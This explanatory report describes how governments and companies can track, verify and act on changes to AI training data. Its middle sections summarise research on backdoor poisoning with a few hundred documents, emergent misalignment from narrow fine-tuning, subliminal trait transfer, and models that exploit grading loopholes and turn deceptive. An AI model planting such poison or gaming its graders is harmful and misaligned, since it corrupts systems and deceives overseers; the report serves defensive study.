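# Monitoring changes to AI training data: how governments and companies can track them, check them and act on them

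## What training data is, why it keeps changing, and what monitoring it means

Training data is the very large collection of text, images, sound, video or computer code from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a network of numbers, called weights, with random values. During training, a program hides the next word of a passage, has the model predict it, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is slightly closer. After trillions of predictions, the weights hold grammar, facts and habits of phrasing that nobody entered by hand.

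A model's training corpus is all the data its developer uses to train it, across every stage of training. Developers keep changing that corpus, and regulators, publishers and researchers increasingly want to know how. Monitoring training data means tracking what developers add to the corpus and remove from it over time, and which version of the data they used to train each version of the model.

### From raw text to a working model

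The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a model on it, refine the model in post-training, build it into a product, release it, and keep updating it. Pre-training is the largest stage, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful. In post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people preferred or that a program could check, such as the solution to a maths problem.

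Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data, shows how much the stages of training can differ in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then "mid-training" on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, and then training on another 50 to 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at about 45 billion tokens, which is under 1 percent of the total. A regulator who looked only at volume would therefore overlook the stage that shapes how the model behaves towards its users.

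The names of the training stages are also a poor guide to the data used in them. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning, traditionally used in post-training, into mid-training. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models, did the same and also included records of AI agents at work from the start of mid-training. A rule that covered only "post-training data" would miss all of this mid-training data.

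### Where the data comes from

Most training data comes from the web. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reused the pre-training mixture for Olmo 3, reports that 76 percent of it is from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies the public web and gives the copies away. Scientific PDFs make up about 14 percent and code about 7 percent. The rest is mathematics, research papers and a small amount of Wikipedia.

Commercial developers draw on more kinds of source and give fewer numbers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure on a fixed template, names nearly every kind there is:

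- pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026
- public datasets, including Common Crawl
- non-public material from partners, such as archives
- conversations from products like ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs
- examples that people made for the purpose, some of them experienced professionals reproducing real office work
- synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model produced; here the models included GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

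Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar but shorter list. Anthropic also hires workers through data platforms to choose between answers and try to make the model misbehave.

Synthetic data was once a supplement, but it can now make up nearly half of a training corpus. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the K2 Team's corpus are synthetic. The team did not verify most of these, and it neither compared the maths solutions with reference answers nor ran the generated code. It argues that each token in a document is a small lesson, so an error like "2+2=5" is one bad lesson among many good ones. That may be right, but anyone tracing the origins of such a corpus still has to ask about the models that wrote it as well as the websites it draws on.

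### Why the corpus does not stand still

Common Crawl, the largest source of training data, announced a new crawl for each month from January to August 2026. According to its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, and about a third of the addresses (0.7 billion) had not appeared in any earlier crawl. A developer who processed the August crawl in the same way as the July one would get a different corpus.

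Training data can also lose material. Publishers send Common Crawl legal requests to opt out, and the organisation now publishes the full list. An article in *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers, but Common Crawl calls the article false and misleading. Website owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say their crawlers follow it. Owners can edit that file at any time, so the pages open to crawlers change too.

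Licences affect which data developers use and how much of it they can publish. Ettinger and colleagues found that a public dataset of rewritten maths pages raised their model's scores, but another company's Llama models had generated it, and it carried licence restrictions. They used the same prompt with a different model to make their own version of 5.6 billion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that the developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, licensed a commercial source, Genios, and can publish statistics about it but not its text. Outsiders can rebuild about 99 percent of the training mixture, which is everything except the licensed text.

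Filters probably affect more text than any of these changes. For Olmo 3's web data, the early filters cut the pool by 84.6 percent, leaving about 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates then reduced it to 9.7 billion. A separate filter for personal information removed 4.9 percent of the remaining scientific PDFs, using rules about which types of document people write for the public, such as conference papers but not bank statements. Each step has settings, and a modest change to one of them could plausibly alter the corpus more than a year of deletion requests, yet look like routine engineering.

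The corpus can change even when no documents are added or removed, because developers decide how often the model sees each kind of text. Ettinger and colleagues illustrate one scheme that discards the lowest-quality 40 percent of documents and repeats the best 5 percent seven times. They tuned the share of each kind of text while their sources were still being "constantly refined and updated". The PDFs arrived so late that the team needed a method for adding new data to a mixture they had already settled.

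People's conversations with one model, and that model's output, can also become training data for the next, as OpenAI's list shows.

### Data updates and model updates

People often treat data updates and the two kinds of model update as the same thing. A *data update* is any addition, removal, relabelling or reweighting of training data. A *model update* is a change to a model already in use. The developer either retrains the model, which alters its weights, or leaves the weights alone and changes another part of the system.

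A developer can change training data without any visible update to a model. The K2 Team replaced the data mixture of its largest model part-way through pre-training, after 7.05 trillion tokens, and trained on the new mixture for another 8.05 trillion. The new mixture had more web text, and it shifted weight from source code to worked reasoning about code. No user could have noticed the change, because there was no product yet. A developer can also delete a document from storage after a model has learned from it, but the model stays unchanged until someone retrains it.

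Developers can retrain a model without new data. The Allen Institute, for example, made Olmo 3.1 Think by running reinforcement learning for longer.

A model's behaviour can change considerably even when its weights stay the same. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells them as two products because Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, which Mythos will carry out for vetted users. A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, can also change behaviour. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its own chat product improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

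System prompts can also contain facts. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog a passage from Claude Opus 5's system prompt about export controls that came after the model's training data ended. The model could have got this information only from the system prompt, so a tester who received a correct answer about the controls would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had retrained the model on recent news.

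### The supply chain, and who can see what

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) sorts the people who handle training data into producers, aggregators, processors, vendors, model developers and evaluators. Following one newspaper article as it passes between these groups shows why monitoring is hard.

The newspaper, as the producer, can see from its server logs which crawlers fetched the article, at least when the crawler identifies itself, as Anthropic says ClaudeBot does. It cannot tell from the logs whether the article passed the filters or how many times a model trained on it.

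An aggregator such as Common Crawl knows that the article is in its archive and can say so publicly. It can see little of what happens afterwards, because anyone may download the archive and keep a copy. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that data is easy to copy and that one party's use of it leaves no less for others, so tracking every copy of a dataset is nearly impossible once it has been released. They contrast this with computing power, which needs buildings full of specialised hardware, whereas a dataset fits on hard drives.

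If the newspaper had licensed its archive, the article might have come through a vendor instead. Vendors include picture agencies such as Getty Images and firms that supply labelled examples, such as Scale AI. A vendor has contracts and delivery records, so it knows who bought what, but it usually doesn't know what share of the final mixture its data made up.

Developers see more of their training data than anyone else, but less than outsiders tend to assume. The research papers from arXiv in Olmo 3's corpus came from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, which included them from another dataset, RedPajama, and they stop at April 2023. For that material, the Allen Institute depends on selections made by two other teams. The developers of Soofi S drew on data pools that the Allen Institute had prepared for Olmo 3, along with several of NVIDIA's datasets. A mistake or deletion in an early dataset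 can therefore take years to reach the later ones, and may never reach them.

Evaluators are the last to get involved. They usually test the finished model, or versions of it that the developer gives them, and have to guess from the model's behaviour what data it was trained on.

### Measuring once, and measuring again

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines monitoring as "the process of operationalizing measurement over time", where measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. Its example of a single measurement is Gender Shades, a 2018 project that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to turn such audits into a continuous stream of results, since "AI systems are not static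 products" and a system that passes a test this year may have been trained on new data by the next.

Counting the German text in one version of a corpus is measurement, and monitoring means repeating that count in every version by the same method.

Using the same method for each count matters because a different method can change the result. *SwaFlow* reports 6.35 trillion tokens in a mixture that Ettinger and colleagues describe as 6 trillion. The *SwaFlow* team used a different tokenizer and left out one deduplication step. If the two figures had come from successive versions of one company's corpus, a regulator might have mistaken the difference for growth.

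Whittlestone and Clark's assumption about access does not carry over to training data. They imagined governments testing systems that any customer could buy, and said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal property. That works for a face-recognition product, but a training corpus usually sits inside the company, so whoever wants to monitor it needs the developer's cooperation, a legal power to demand information, or some way of inferring the data from the model.

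### What people want from it

Hausenloy and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety. They worry about models that acquire dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons, and about data poisoning, in which attackers plant material in public sources to corrupt models trained on them. Totals are nearly useless for this purpose, because a small specialised dataset may matter more than a trillion tokens of ordinary web text. A safety reviewer needs to search the contents.

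Writers, artists, publishers and people whose personal details are online ask the narrower question of whether a particular item is in the training data and, if someone promised to remove it, whether it is gone. Answering that requires dated records of individual items.

Those who care about fair coverage of languages and social groups need proportions instead. Whittlestone and Clark suggest, as one pilot project, surveying who is and isn't represented in existing datasets and using public money to fill the gaps. Such figures are scarce. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two, neither of them among the 14 most open, met their standard for disclosing the mix of languages.

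Governments that want to steer AI development need figures they can compare across companies and years. Whittlestone and Clark note that growth in datasets can be an early sign of progress. In computer vision, companies went from training on millions of images to billions, and a government that had tracked this could have anticipated more capable systems.

These aims can also conflict. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist text, which a developer may want to filter out but a model may need to see in order to recognise racism. Both a safety team that could record the removal as an improvement and a group that could record it as a loss, because it relies on the model to catch abuse, would need to know about it.

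For a company or a regulator, monitoring follows a rough order. First, someone has to establish how much a change in the data can change a model, since that determines how closely the data needs watching. The developer has to record every change. The developer and the regulator have to decide which changes must be reported and what to publish about the corpus. An independent party should then check that the records are accurate, by inspecting the data or asking for proof. Testers have to watch the updated model from outside, in case it behaves in ways no one would expect from the records. When they find a problem, someone needs the means to act on it. Each of these tasks also needs an owner, which could be the company, a regulator or a new institution.

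## How much a change in training data can change a model

Researchers measure the effect of a change in training data by training two models that differ only in that change and comparing them. For the largest commercial models, each comparison would require a second full training run, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from brief fine-tuning of larger ones. This evidence is still enough to rule out the most obvious way to monitor a corpus, which is to check big changes closely and let small ones through.

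### A few hundred documents

Most research on data poisoning has dealt with backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. An ordinary test won't include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass it.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models fairly safe, since an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents could be enough, whatever the size of the corpus. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another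 name for weights). Half of the models saw about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power well, and the rest saw either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured the perplexity of the output, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

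The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

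Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data so that models would comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared. When they increased the clean data for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained without poisoned data.

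Statistics about a whole corpus would never reveal a change this small. If 250 documents were still enough for a corpus like Olmo 3's, with 5.9 trillion tokens, they would make up one token in 14 million. A reviewer who read a random million of its 9.7 billion web documents would have about a 1 in 40 chance of finding any of them. It is very uncertain whether 250 would be enough at that scale, because Souly and colleagues tested nothing above 260 billion tokens. Anthropic also limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

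The study leaves open whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive post-training, which every commercial chatbot goes through. But further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tests a subtler poison, text that favours one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the bias was about as strong in a model with 1.3 billion parameters as in one with 65 million. After fine-tuning on clean instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the heaviest dose raised the rate of favourable answers by 19 points before fine-tuning and by 2.6 points after it.

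That trend is encouraging, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. Some evidence also conflicts with it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which bad behaviour planted during pre-training survived two common kinds of post-training.

Poison that simply lowers the quality of the corpus follows a different rule, and here the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known fraction of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

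Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the fraction of corrupted tokens, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Halder and colleagues prove that if training responded smoothly to small amounts of corruption, a would normally equal 2, so halving the corruption would cut Δ to a quarter. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, and it varied with model size and training length. A developer therefore can't assume that a level of corruption that is tolerable in a small model is also tolerable in a larger one.

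A company that tracks a model's perplexity on clean text would probably notice if a crawler had started to collect garbage. It would have little chance of noticing a backdoor, because attackers design backdoors so that the model behaves normally on ordinary text.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

A few thousand fine-tuning examples can change how a model behaves on subjects outside those examples. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

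*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers and asked them 44 test questions. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, and training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

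Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for people reviewing the data to spot. A log entry such as "6,000 examples of car-maintenance advice" would also fit the harmless dataset and the harmful one equally well.

Even an accurate list of the flaws in training data may not show how the data will change a model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that insecure code did not cause misalignment in a control experiment where Betley and colleagues framed it as educational. A program that scanned the code for vulnerabilities would have flagged both this dataset and the one that did cause misalignment.

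Wang and colleagues looked inside the model to find out why so few examples had such a large effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components, and looked for components that became more active after fine-tuning. One of them, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers, and when they turned it down in the misaligned models, the bad behaviour decreased. A plausible explanation is that pre-training had already given the model a representation of malicious characters, and the bad advice only had to strengthen it. Repair took similarly few examples, with about 200 harmless ones suppressing the misalignment caused by the insecure code.

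Wang and colleagues found some of the limits of this effect. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in the grading of real coding tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly misaligned. Data written by people rather than by a model produced broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned.

Later studies make the phenomenon look even more fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment and found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A handful of good examples at first appeared to correct the model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The 200-example repair was a different experiment, so this result doesn't refute it, but a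 developer would be unwise to rely on such a repair without checking for the same artefact.

Datasets also differ in how they cause misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) extracted the patterns of internal activity associated with misalignment in two 32-billion-parameter models. The patterns from different advice datasets were similar to each other but not to those from insecure code. Removing a model's own pattern reduced its misalignment, but removing the insecure-code model's pattern instead increased it. A detector built from one bad dataset could therefore miss misalignment caused by another.

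Rates of emergent misalignment are also hard to compare between studies. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the rates depend on which few questions testers ask, which model judges the answers and where testers set the threshold. They applied a broader test of eight behaviours to eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a fine-tuned model's score on a question from the original model's internal activity on that question, so there may be some warning signs before training starts. But a description of a fine-tuning dataset is not yet enough to predict whether emergent misalignment will appear or how strong it will be.

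### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader could have seen that the car advice was bad, but training data can also change a model in ways that a reader could not see. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's output, although the output has no visible connection with the trait.

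van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment independently. They proceeded as follows:

1. Tell the teacher, in a system prompt, that it loves a certain animal.
2. Have it continue thousands of number sequences.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
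4. Fine-tune the student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student that trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt.

The original finding held up, and the researchers then tested other traits. The effect was stronger with politicians than with animals. A version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred him. The control student model named him in about 0.06 percent.

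The team also tested whether a statistical classifier could tell one teacher's numbers from the control's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more advanced detector might do better, but an inspector reading the files would see only lists of numbers.

Results varied widely between models and traits. Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that were supposed to favor those animals. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted traits, though more weakly than numbers did.

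The most serious challenge comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on, whose size is controlled by a setting called the rank. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. In one case, a Qwen student named the wolf about 50 percent of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training and 13 percent of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9 percent before fine-tuning. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1.

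This makes subliminal learning look less threatening, but it is still a concern because LoRA is a common way to adapt models and companies often keep the same system prompt in training and in use. On the other hand, van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication doesn't refute the objection. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method.

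Other experiments help explain when transfer happens. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether adding a fixed signal to the model's internal activity could produce a trait directly. Where this failed, as it did for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, subliminal learning failed too. The signals worked less reliably on text from a different model, which fits the finding that transfer is weaker between models.

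Models can pick up traits from more realistic material than numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases in ordinary language, aggressively filtered for content, and found strong transfer for two of five traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a student only on its own answers, which a judge model scored. The student saw none of the judge's text but still picked up its hidden trait. They detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student's.

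The text in a corpus such as the K2 Team's, which has 10 trillion synthetic tokens, may give no clue to how it will affect a model trained on it. A useful record therefore has to name the model that wrote the text, the instructions that model followed, and the base model it was built from. The record needs the same details for models that only give scores, which a list of training documents would omit.

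### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Monitors will often start with a model that has begun to behave oddly and have to work out which data caused it. Hausenloy and colleagues caution that some behaviours may not trace clearly to specific training examples, and attempts to trace them largely support this.

In principle the test is simple: remove one training example, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour changes. For a corpus of billions of documents that would mean billions of training runs. *Influence functions*, a method from statistics, estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use this formula:

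I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

- I(z, z′) is the influence of a training example z on the model's performance on another piece of text, z′, such as the odd answer.
- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the finished model predicts a piece of text.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss. It has one number for each weight, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in that weight.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change.
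- H⁻¹ is the inverse of that table, and the small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single score.

From right to left, the formula starts with the pull that example z exerted on each weight. Multiplying by H⁻¹ estimates how far the weights would shift if that pull were slightly weaker. The last step calculates how that shift would change the loss on z′. A high score means the model would predict z′ less well without z.

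The difficulty is H, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three shortcuts. GradSim ignores H and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar estimates H from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it for each layer using much smaller tables. Even so, the experiments took 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time, including failed runs, with small models that had seen at most 5.6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's pre-training corpus is about a thousand times larger, and the team scored only a sample of around 5 million sentences.

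The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change in the weights would lower the loss, but developers rarely train for that long. Because the formula estimates the effect of one example at a time, it can miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

Evidence on whether the method works is mixed. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that it performed poorly across a range of tasks and suggested that earlier successes came from well-chosen cases. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which introduced TrackStar, reported more encouraging results. TrackStar searched a 160-billion-token corpus for examples that had influenced an 8-billion-parameter model, without first narrowing the corpus down.

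Those studies had no case in which the right answer was known, so Sindlinger and colleagues set out to create one. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain property, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property. For a grammatical pattern like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent did. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30 percent, while a keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts about the world, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the best figure was 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in the other.

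Facts were also hard to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 19 percent in one model and 20 percent in the other. Accuracy on some facts rose, because deleting "Warsaw", for example, removed a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Among the ten sentences that most influenced each fact in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent mentioned only one half of it and 19 percent mentioned both. A model can apparently piece together a fact from sentences that don't state it, so a developer can't assume that deleting the documents that do state it will stop the next model from producing it.

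People want two different things from attribution, which causes part of the confusion. A publisher usually wants to find the passage that contains a statement, and *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* found that keyword search was still better at this. A safety team wants to find the text that changed the model's behaviour, and influence functions were better at that. The two results moved closer together as models and corpora grew, so small experiments may understate how well attribution would work on a commercial model.

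*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that data attribution methods should be judged by whether they help developers make better pre-training decisions, and that they are especially useful for explaining why certain examples matter. That is a sensible standard for a company, which can test a method's findings by retraining a small model, but a regulator seeking to penalise someone would need firmer evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues themselves warn that influence scores could lead to unfair compensation or misplaced blame.

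### What the overall mixture predicts

The large numbers are still useful, because the data a developer adds in bulk has a strong and fairly predictable effect on what the model can do. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that regulators pay too much attention to the size of models and too little to their data. One of their examples is a test in which models outline objects in photographs. UniLSeg, a specialised model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while Google's general-purpose PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the example is better evidence that size can mislead than that data explains the gap.

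Developers' forecasting methods give direct evidence of how much training data affects a model. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes formulas that predict a model's loss from the number of training tokens, the number of parameters and the data mixture. In the simplest formulas, the mixture determines the lowest loss the model can approach, but not how quickly the model approaches it.

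*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) compared models trained with and without computer code and tested them on a set of programming problems. In a scaling law, an exponent sets how quickly extra data reduces the loss. This exponent fell from 0.45 to 0.18 when the corpus contained no code. Doubling the data therefore removes about 27 percent of the loss that more data can remove when the corpus includes code, but about 12 percent when it doesn't. As a result, a model trained without code falls further behind as the corpus grows.

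Developers can also forecast test scores. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) fits one formula that predicts loss from the data mixture and another that converts loss into accuracy. It uses small models to predict the results of larger ones. The conversion had a low error on all 14 benchmarks. Companies that use such methods have estimates of a new mixture's effects before they train on it, and a regulator could ask to see them.

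Some very large changes in training data have surprisingly little effect. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) replaced its entire pre-training mixture with C4, an older public collection of web text. Accuracy on eight tasks still improved with computing power along the same kind of curve, although the models did no better than guessing on code and maths. If this result holds more widely, replacing one month's Common Crawl with the next would probably barely change a model's general abilities, despite hundreds of millions of new pages.

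The forecasts describe averages over large portions of the corpus and many test questions. If a developer cut code from 7 percent of a corpus to nothing, an outsider could expect, without any testing, that the model would be worse at programming. But until someone tested the model, the outsider could conclude almost nothing from learning that the developer had added 6,000 answers about car maintenance.

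## Keeping a record of every change inside the company

A developer needs a list of every file in each version of the corpus, so that staff can compare one version with the next, as programmers do with code. The corpus's total size would reveal a new crawl of several trillion tokens but not a file of 6,000 fine-tuning answers, though either can change the model.

### Freezing and fingerprinting a version

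The developer first freezes the corpus by saving a version that nobody can alter. Crawlers and filters keep running, so without a frozen version the company could not tell which data a training run had used. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes two tools, DVC and lakeFS, that save snapshots of a dataset. The developer can record which snapshot a training run used while other staff go on collecting and cleaning data.

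The next step is to give each file a fingerprint, called a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether a file has changed, but not how much.

The developer then combines the hashes into one value with a Merkle tree:

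1. Hash every document.
2. Put the hashes in pairs, and hash each pair together.
3. Do the same with the results, and repeat until only one hash, the root, is left.

If anyone alters, adds or removes a document, the root changes. A developer can give the root to an outsider without revealing any data, and can't later pass off a different dataset as the original. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), the developer proves that a document belongs to the dataset by supplying the document's hash and the hashes that combine with it on the way to the root. For the 9.7 billion web documents in Olmo 3's corpus, that would be 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The scheme also adds a random number before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise hash likely phone numbers, for example, until one matched.

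Hashing a very large training corpus is practical. At four bytes per token, a corpus of 20 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes. One processor core that hashes a gigabyte a second would finish in about 22 hours, and a developer can divide the work among many cores.

Developers pack many documents into each file, so rerunning a filter can change every file's hash even though it keeps most of the documents. Hashing each document separately avoids this, and 9.7 billion hashes would need only about 310 gigabytes. For labelled data in tables, *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) builds a separate hash tree for each column, so a comparison can find a single altered label in 100,000 rows.

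*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which documents a 3.1-billion-word corpus of Polish from before 1918, shows the procedure working on a small scale. The team hashed all 298,102 documents when it froze the corpus and checked its working copy against those hashes. Every cleaning step then produced a machine-readable report that recorded the step's settings and inputs, when it ran and a hash of its script.

### What cleaning does to the record

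Those reports matter because cleaning can destroy evidence of where text came from. If a newspaper article appeared on four websites and deduplication kept only one copy, that copy may carry the address of a site that reposted the article. A search for the newspaper's address would then miss the article.

Deletion requests then become hard to carry out. If the newspaper asks the developer to remove its article and the developer deletes the surviving copy, the next round of deduplication may start from the raw crawl and keep one of the other three. The developer therefore has to record the addresses of discarded duplicates and keep a block list of deleted items. A hash matches only exact copies, so the developer also needs a way to recognise near-copies of items on the block list.

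Deleting data also conflicts with keeping frozen versions of it. One tool in Ai2's *Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models* lets programmers check whether their code is in The Stack, a public dataset of source code, and opt out of future versions, but this doesn't settle what to do about the old ones. A company can delete an item's text from a frozen version and keep its hash. The hash still shows that the item was there and lets anyone recalculate the root, but nobody can then rerun the old training exactly.

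Permissions change too, so the record needs the date of each crawl and what the website allowed on that date. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the permissions of 14,000 web domains behind three public corpora. In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens came from sites whose robots.txt files completely barred at least one of the AI-related crawlers in the study. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 percent, and among news sites in the sample of the largest domains it was nearly 45 percent. One of the corpora, C4, came from a crawl in April 2019, before most of these restrictions existed.

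Cleaning instructions also have to be exact. The released web data for Olmo 3's pre-training marks some passages for removal as duplicates but doesn't specify how to remove them, so *SwaFlow* left them in. The marked passages appear in 14.3 percent of the documents but make up only 1.63 percent of the text. Two teams could therefore build corpora that differ in one web document out of seven but contain almost the same amount of text.

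### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, split into 20,000 files of a billion tokens each. For version 2, it adds 3 trillion tokens of new web text and 6,000 fine-tuning examples about car maintenance (3 million tokens). It also removes a licensed archive of 500 billion tokens because the contract has ended.

The developer writes a manifest, a machine-readable list of the files in a dataset version with their sources, sizes and fingerprints. Two of the new entries might look like this:

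| Field | Web file | Fine-tuning file |
|---|---|---|
| Name | web/2026-08/part-0001 | post-training/car-advice-01 |
| Size | 1 billion tokens | 6,000 examples, 3 million tokens |
| SHA-256 (shortened) | 4be1…90c7 | d82a…173f |
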